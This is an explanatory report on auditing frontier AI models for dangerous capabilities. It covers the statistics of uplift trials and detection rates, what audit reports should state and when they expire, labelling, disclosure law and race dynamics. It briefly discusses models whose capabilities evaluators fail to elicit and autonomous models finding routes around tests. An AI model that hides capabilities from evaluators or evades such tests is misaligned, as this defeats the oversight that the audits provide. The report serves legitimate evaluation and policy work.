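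The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting novices' success by three quarters or more than doubling it. That makes the result weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group.

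The trial's statistical power, 36%, corresponds to an auditor's sensitivity. Suppose a reader initially thinks AI is equally likely to double the odds of success or to have no effect. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a non-significant result should lower the reader's probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%.

The rest of the data point towards a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five tasks and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Those who succeeded at cell culture also did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered measure.

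Researchers can support a claim that a model gives no meaningful help only if they decide beforehand how much help would matter and then rule out that much help. The pooled interval rules out a tripling of success but not a doubling. Whether that is reassuring depends on how large an increase the relying party considers meaningful.

The result is also specific to the users and models in the trial. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The models in the trial date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best.

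### Testing while models become more dangerous

Evaluators also have to keep up with a series of models, each possibly more dangerous than the last. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) calculates how late evaluators are likely to notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

They place all dangers on a single scale, y, and assume that evaluators can rank tests by the level of danger each one detects. A function r(y), the test sensitivity rate, describes how well the tests cover each point on the scale. Any test aimed above the model's true level fails automatically, so there are no false alarms. The evaluators' estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that they miss the crossing is

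exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

If the rate is a constant k, this becomes exp(−k(y − y*)).

Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. They compare two test programmes, one with four times the rate of the other. Their results correspond to rates of 2 and 0.5.

| Coverage of the scale | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10, starting from a rate of 2 | The same, starting from a rate of 0.5 |
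|---|---|---|
| Equally good throughout | Almost zero | 8% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6, and the threshold is well above that point | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Even good tests are nearly useless for a threshold beyond their range. If coverage is equal throughout and danger rises by one level per period, evaluators notice that the threshold has been crossed after half a period on average at the higher rate and one and a half periods at the lower rate. Their estimate of the danger also stays about 1/k below the truth, or half a level at the higher rate and two levels at the lower rate.

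If evaluators put all their effort into tests beyond the threshold, they can't see models approaching it and may have no time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe dangers.

In this model, adding a new set of tests adds its rate to the old one and multiplies the chances of a miss, just as two independent auditors who each have a 40% chance of missing something have a 16% chance of both missing it. Bova and colleagues assume that new tests are independent of old ones at the same level. Tests that copy the developer's methods break that assumption and may add almost nothing to r. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that r is hard to estimate from real evaluations and that the model's strong assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The model is useful for finding where gaps in testing do the most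 damage, but not for calculating probabilities in an actual audit.

### What the report should state

A reader can do these calculations only if the auditor supplies the inputs.

| Item | What the auditor should state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The task, and whether the model can do it or the auditor failed to elicit it |
| Version | The exact checkpoint, its safeguards and the dates of testing |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, computing budget, fine-tuning, and which of these came from the developer |
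| Result and bound | Successes, tries and tasks, with an interval, the scoring rule and the auditor's estimated sensitivity |
| Assumptions | What must be true for the test to support the claim, and the reasons for believing it |
| Gaps in access | What the auditor asked for and did not get, and what the developer removed from the report |
| Expiry | A date, and the events that would end the report's validity sooner |

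Naming the version tested prevents needless arguments. Some people thought Claude Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at hacking, and others thought it was about the same. Both sides could cite genuine test results because, as Epoch AI explains, the name covered two versions. An early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger.

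AISI gives a good example of how to word a claim. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's test set and the model runs in AISI's setup with 2.5 million tokens per task. A reader who leaves out any of these conditions is making a claim that AISI did not make.

The assumptions need more than a list. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations and outside experts to review the reasons. An auditor can apply the same discipline to its own work. For an existing model, there are three main assumptions:

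- The evaluators have considered every route by which the model could cause the harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real one. If there is another way to do the real task that doesn't need the tested skill, failing the test proves little.
- The evaluators got enough out of the model: more than an attacker could, or close to its true limit if the worry is harm that it might cause on its own.

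Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find routes that no human would consider. They say that if an assumption lacks support, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests. The auditor can still publish that the model failed these 300 attempts, but should not claim that it is incapable of the task.

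A statistical interval covers only part of the uncertainty. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index of benchmarks gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times overall, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. More data of the same kind would not resolve either doubt.

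The same study is a good example of how to report gaps. METR gave the dates of its access, 12 August to 29 October, and said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. Because readers know they haven't seen all the evidence, they can sensibly decide how much to trust METR.

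Here is how the main finding of an invented audit might read:

> Between 1 and 26 June, the auditor tried to get checkpoint 14 of the model, without safety training, to break into a hardened test network. Each of the 300 attempts used up to 50 million tokens and one of three scaffolds, one of which the developer supplied. All 300 failed. If the attempts were independent, the success rate in this setup is below 1% with 95% confidence. In trials with planted capabilities, the same team found 18 of the 30 capabilities. The developer did not allow fine-tuning.

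The auditors detected the capability in 18 of 30 planted trials, which suggests a sensitivity of 60%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 77%. If a reader initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model had the capability, and assumed a 5% false alarm rate, an audit that found nothing would lower that chance to 4.5%, or to between 2.6% and 6.5% across the interval. The lack of fine-tuning is a reason to lean towards 6.5%, unless the planted trials had the same restriction.

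### When the report stops being valid

An auditor can sometimes extend a finding to a later model if it states the conditions. METR had concluded that further small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models operating beyond human control. It applied that conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it saw no important changes in what the model had access to, how OpenAI had built it or what training had rewarded. If any of those had changed, METR would have needed a new argument.

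A report should name the events that would end its validity:

- The developer trains the model further or replaces the checkpoint. As AISI points out, notable jumps in ability don't always come with a new release.
- The developer gives the model new tools or a better way to keep its notes.
- Someone publishes a method that gets much more out of the model, or prices fall so far that attackers can afford more computing than the auditor used.
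- The model's weights leak or the developer publishes them, so that anyone can fine-tune it.
- Someone finds a serious fault in the test or demonstrates the capability elsewhere.

An expiry date is still necessary, because the auditor may not hear about these events. For a finding that covers a developer's later models, the auditor can estimate a date from the trend. METR put GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Suppose the auditor would be concerned about a time horizon of 40 hours, and time horizons double every 4.2 months, the rate that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks (at 80% reliability). Later models would reach 40 hours in about 16 months if the central estimate is right, but in less than 12 months if the top of the range is, so a cautious auditor would use the shorter period.

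Even that period may be too long, because the trend can change. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. An expiry period calculated from the November estimate would have been 70% longer than one calculated from the February estimate.

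### How people use a quality label

Many readers will see only a summary or a label. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people act on one. Their 330 online participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. The good systems were right 90% of the time and the bad ones, called "lemons", 15%. The researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

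One group of participants saw no information about the systems. A second group saw a partial label, which gave an accuracy score that was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A third group saw a full label, which added the quality of the system's training data and so identified every lemon.

The partial label helped people choose better systems but did not make them use AI more often. When three of the ten systems were lemons, it raised earnings by about 36 coins per task, equivalent to a little over one extra correct answer in ten. The gain was about 24 coins with six lemons, and there was no significant gain with nine.

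The label's meaning depended on how many systems were lemons, just as the meaning of a clean audit depends on how likely the model was to have the capability before the audit. With three lemons, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good. With nine, only one of four was, so a participant who picked a high-scoring system at random would be right about 34% of the time and would do better without AI. Participants still handed too many decisions to the AI. A label on an AI audit should therefore include how common the capability is among similar models, or at least how often the auditor misses it.

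Erlei and colleagues tested full labels only with nine lemons and one good system, on 30 people. Those participants could identify the good system with certainty but gave it only 57.7% of decisions. They lost 147 coins on average as a result, nearly a fifth of what they could have earned by always using it. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or a general distrust of AI might explain why they didn't use it more.

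Regulators and insurers have more at stake than the experiment's participants, who earned a few pence per answer, and they can hire someone to read the whole report. The experiment also concerned an ability that users wanted, so it doesn't show how people would read a label about a dangerous one. But it supports putting a short, accurate label on the front of an audit report, stating the claim, version, bound and expiry date, with the full details behind it for anyone who needs to check them.

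## Setting legal duties to test and disclose

An auditor can report only on abilities that somebody has tested. A developer that would have to publish a bad result may decide not to run the test, so a badly designed disclosure law can leave everyone, including the developer, knowing less about the model.

### How a duty to disclose can reward ignorance

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, studied sellers who can test their product's quality and concluded, paradoxically, that a seller will fail to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

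This happens because buyers interpret silence differently under the two rules. If disclosure is voluntary, they value every silent seller's product less, because some silent sellers are hiding bad results. A seller can escape that suspicion only by testing. If the law makes sellers publish whatever they know, and sellers obey, a silent seller must not know how good its product is. Buyers then treat the product as average, and the seller has much less reason to test.

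Suppose again that customers want an ability, that its quality can be anything from 0 to 1, and that half of developers have tested their models. Under voluntary disclosure, readers value silence at 0.414, as in Dye's model. A developer that tests can publish a score above that and hide a lower one, so readers value its model at 0.586 on average, about 0.17 more than if it had not tested. Under mandatory disclosure, readers value an untested model at 0.50, and tested models also average 0.50. Developers then gain nothing on average by testing, so they will not test if it costs even a little.

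More testing is not always better. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) distinguishes information that can raise the value of something from mere foreknowledge. If a test only tells a developer early what everyone will soon find out, the developer gains at other developers' expense and the cost of testing is wasted. Shavell concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information, and that it is desirable to require sellers to disclose. Buyers may need the freedom to keep silent, because an oil company that had to tell a farmer what lay under his field before buying it would have little reason to survey the field.

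*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies the same reasoning to dangerous products. Firms learn more about their products' risks under voluntary disclosure, but consumers learn only the favorable findings, so either rule can be better overall. One argument for voluntary disclosure is that firms often have too little reason to test. If demand is linear and disclosure is mandatory, information is worth exactly half as much to the firm as to society. A test that costs 7 and is worth 10 to society should go ahead, but it is worth only 5 to the firm, so the firm won't pay for it.

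This argument for voluntary disclosure is weaker when the risk is a dangerous AI capability. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the extra testing helps consumers because more firms discover that their product is safe and can prove it. An AI developer can't prove that its system lacks a dangerous capability, so extra testing would give outsiders little they could use. It might still lead the developer to add safeguards, a benefit Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out. Their model also assumes that a product harms the people who buy it, so bad news reduces demand. The victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack usually aren't the developer's customers, though the attacker may be one.

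### What changes a developer's decision to test

Suppose that testing costs a developer 1, and that knowing what its model can do is worth 5, because it can fix faults and plan the release. There is a 20% chance that the test will reveal a dangerous capability, and disclosing that would cost 50 in delays, restrictions and lost sales. If the developer may keep the finding to itself, it gains 4 by testing. If it must disclose the finding, its expected result is

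5 − 1 − 0.2 × 50 = −6

so it doesn't test.

With these numbers, the developer tests only if it thinks the chance of finding the capability is below 8%. A duty to disclose is therefore most likely to discourage testing of the models that need it most. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, identify a related weakness in Shavell's result. They find that mandatory disclosure gives the ideal outcome if buyers and sellers start out equally informed, but not if owners know more about their assets even before they investigate.

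A legislator could require developers to test, but a developer could then choose a poor test. Suppose a token test costs 0.1, teaches the developer nothing useful and finds only 5% of dangerous capabilities, while a thorough test finds all of them. The table compares four rules. The third sets an expected penalty of 15 for running no test. Under the fourth, a developer that misses a dangerous capability pays for the resulting harm, which costs 100. If the developer finds the capability, its safeguards prevent the harm.

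| Rule | No test | Token test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duties | 0 | −0.1 | +4 |
| Must disclose findings | 0 | −0.6 | −6 |
| Must disclose findings and run some test | −15 | −0.6 | −6 |
| Must disclose findings and pay for harm | −20 | −19.6 | −6 |

If the law only requires developers to test their models, they will run token tests. To get thorough tests, the law has to specify how hard developers must search, or make a poor search expensive. Such specifications can be narrow. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. A law on AI testing could likewise specify a computing budget for tests that soon becomes too small.

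Liability for harm does better in this example because a token test doesn't protect the developer from paying damages. The thorough test is the developer's best choice as long as damages exceed 30. If only half of victims could trace the harm to the model, damages would have to be twice as high. A developer also can't pay more than it owns, which is one argument for compulsory insurance.

The effect of a duty to disclose depends on the form of liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that the disclosure rule then makes no difference, because consumers expect full compensation and ignore the risk. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took too little care. In their model, firms take enough care to avoid paying, so a duty to disclose discourages testing just as it would with no liability. But the care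 they consider is care in making the product. If courts decided that a careful developer would have tested, failing to test could itself count as negligence.

Enforcing a duty to disclose also requires finding out what a developer knows. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a private auditor can't certify that a firm is ignorant, whereas the state can subpoena documents and question people under oath. AI tests usually leave logs, which should make concealment riskier.

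There seems to be no public case of an AI developer skipping a test because it would have had to disclose the result. Developers have strong reasons to know what their models can do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both announced dangerous capabilities. The more realistic worry is probably that a developer will test less thoroughly than it could, for example when it has already applied safeguards as a precaution.

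### What the rules require

The rules differ mainly in whether developers must test, publish, hire an outside auditor or follow a policy that they wrote themselves.

| Rule | Status | What it requires of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Testing of the most capable general-purpose models, and reports to the regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Testing, reports to the regulator and outside evaluation, with exceptions |
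| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Following their own published policy, disclosure, and an annual outside audit of compliance |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Following their own published policy, and disclosure |
| California SB 813 | Signed in September 2026 | Nothing; it sets up a scheme for designating auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, with registration from 2029 | Nothing; it regulates auditors |
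| Connecticut pilot | Enacted in spring 2026 | Nothing; certification is optional |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | An outside audit of risk management |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | A pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator |

The EU comes closest to a duty to test. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, tries to prevent superficial testing by asking them to draw out a model's capabilities as fully as realistic attackers could. It also asks for independent outside evaluators, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is at least as safe as one already assessed. A developer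 that doesn't know its model well would have trouble justifying the second exception.

Illinois has the only American AI law that requires an outside audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a policy on catastrophic risk, and an auditor checks every year whether the company meets the law's requirements for that policy. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

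This audit checks compliance rather than capabilities. If a developer's policy called for weak tests, and the developer ran them and found nothing, an auditor could truthfully report that it had followed its policy. The law slightly limits a developer's freedom to choose its own tests by requiring the policy to cover how the developer sets and assesses danger thresholds, draws on industry standards and brings in third parties. Before releasing a model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved.

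Some of the Illinois duties depend on what the developer knows. Large developers must regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A developer that had made no such assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it might be breaking its own policy. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, a court might have to decide whether a company had "learned" facts that were in its logs but nobody had understood.

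The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that breaks its own policy faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The first fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue that brings a developer under the law. Wilson Sonsini notes that victims cannot sue under either the Illinois law or New York's, so they would have to rely on other law, such as negligence.

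Earlier drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers must instead implement, publish and adhere to their own policies, according to Davis Polk. California's existing law on frontier AI likewise requires large developers to publish a policy and comply with it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York's final amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, which makes them the same as in Illinois.

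Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it is now Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, as the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows. Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* confirms the signing. AI Frontiers wrongly reported that the bill had failed, perhaps because it changed so much. The version that AI Frontiers describes would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met an accredited private organisation's standards, but the enacted version has no such shield.

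SB 813 gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one under the bill. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An audit might therefore help a developer in court, but the developer in the earlier example would test only if that help were worth more than 6.

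Newsom's other new law, AB 1405, requires anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California to register with the state from January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and anyone can report their misconduct. The law should make audits more reliable, but it doesn't require developers to commission them.

Connecticut's pilot resembles SB 813. It lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. If the Act passed, Illinois could accept compliance with it in place of the state's own audit duty, but only if the federal audits were independent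 and at least as demanding. The White House Accord is not legally enforceable, so a developer that broke its pledge would risk only embarrassment and perhaps political trouble.

Anyone relying on a legally required audit shouldn't assume that it tested what the model can do. In Illinois, they should read the developer's policy to find out which tests the audit covers, and the published risk assessments for the results.

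### Whether disclosure makes a race more dangerous

One objection to these duties is that developers who learn how close their rivals are may cut corners on safety to get ahead. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made the best-known version of this argument in *Racing to the precipice* (2016).

In the model, each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Suppose there are two teams, each equally likely to have any skill level from 0 to 4, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. Working out each team's best choice gives the following results.

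| What the teams know | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own skill | 0% |
| Their own skill | 8% |
| Everyone's skill | 23% |

A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' skill keeps full safety, because reducing it would improve the team's chances too little to justify the risk. A team that knows its own skill is low will reduce safety, since it would probably lose otherwise. When every team knows all the teams' skills, the team that is behind abandons safety, and the leader can keep only as much safety as the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.1 results in a 90% chance of disaster.

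Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that this result depends on the unrealistic assumptions that the more capable team is certain to win and that only the winner can cause an accident. They replace the first assumption with a measure of how decisive capability is. At zero, each team is equally likely to win regardless of its efforts. At low levels, cutting corners helps a team so little that the race is safe whatever the teams know. At moderate levels, the race is most dangerous when each team knows only its own capability, because a team may wrongly believe it is behind. Public knowledge is the most dangerous case only when capability is highly decisive.

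Relaxing the second assumption, so that losing teams can also cause accidents, makes the race riskier. Weaker teams take more care, but every team gains less from its own precautions, and this second effect is stronger in the model. Emery-Xu and colleagues tentatively favour revealing capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, and warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

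Whether confidential reporting is a safe compromise depends on how the race is modelled. If a regulator makes developers test and keeps the results secret, each developer learns about its own model and nothing about its rivals. This is safer than publishing in the two-team example, but it is the worst of the three cases in a moderately decisive race. One more audit probably has little effect, because developers already publish many scores that show roughly who is ahead. Rivals also learn less about a developer's overall lead from a report that its model has crossed a danger threshold than from a full table of results.

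In both race models, teams gain information about capability and already understand the danger of cutting corners. Dangerous-capability audits may also reveal dangers that nobody knew about, which could persuade rivals to slow down if they believed the findings. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines why warnings might not have this effect. Two competing labs each have a private warning system and decide whether to pay for a safety project and whether to share their evidence. For fear of falling behind, the labs may set their thresholds for action so high that even compelling warnings don't lead to joint action. If a lab shares only its most alarming evidence, its rival also trusts shared evidence less.

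Suppose that a danger is real 20% of the time. Half of labs are honest and warn only when it is real, while the other half always warn, to slow their rivals down. The danger is then real in only one of every three cases where a lab warns of it, so a rival that wants to be at least 50% sure before pausing will ignore the warning. The concern so far has been that developers hide dangerous capabilities, but developers who want to slow their rivals have a reason to exaggerate them.

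The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are nearly able to verify the evidence themselves. An outside auditor could help by running the same test on the rival's own model. If that model also succeeds, the rival has evidence it can check, and the first lab does not have to hand over a working attack.
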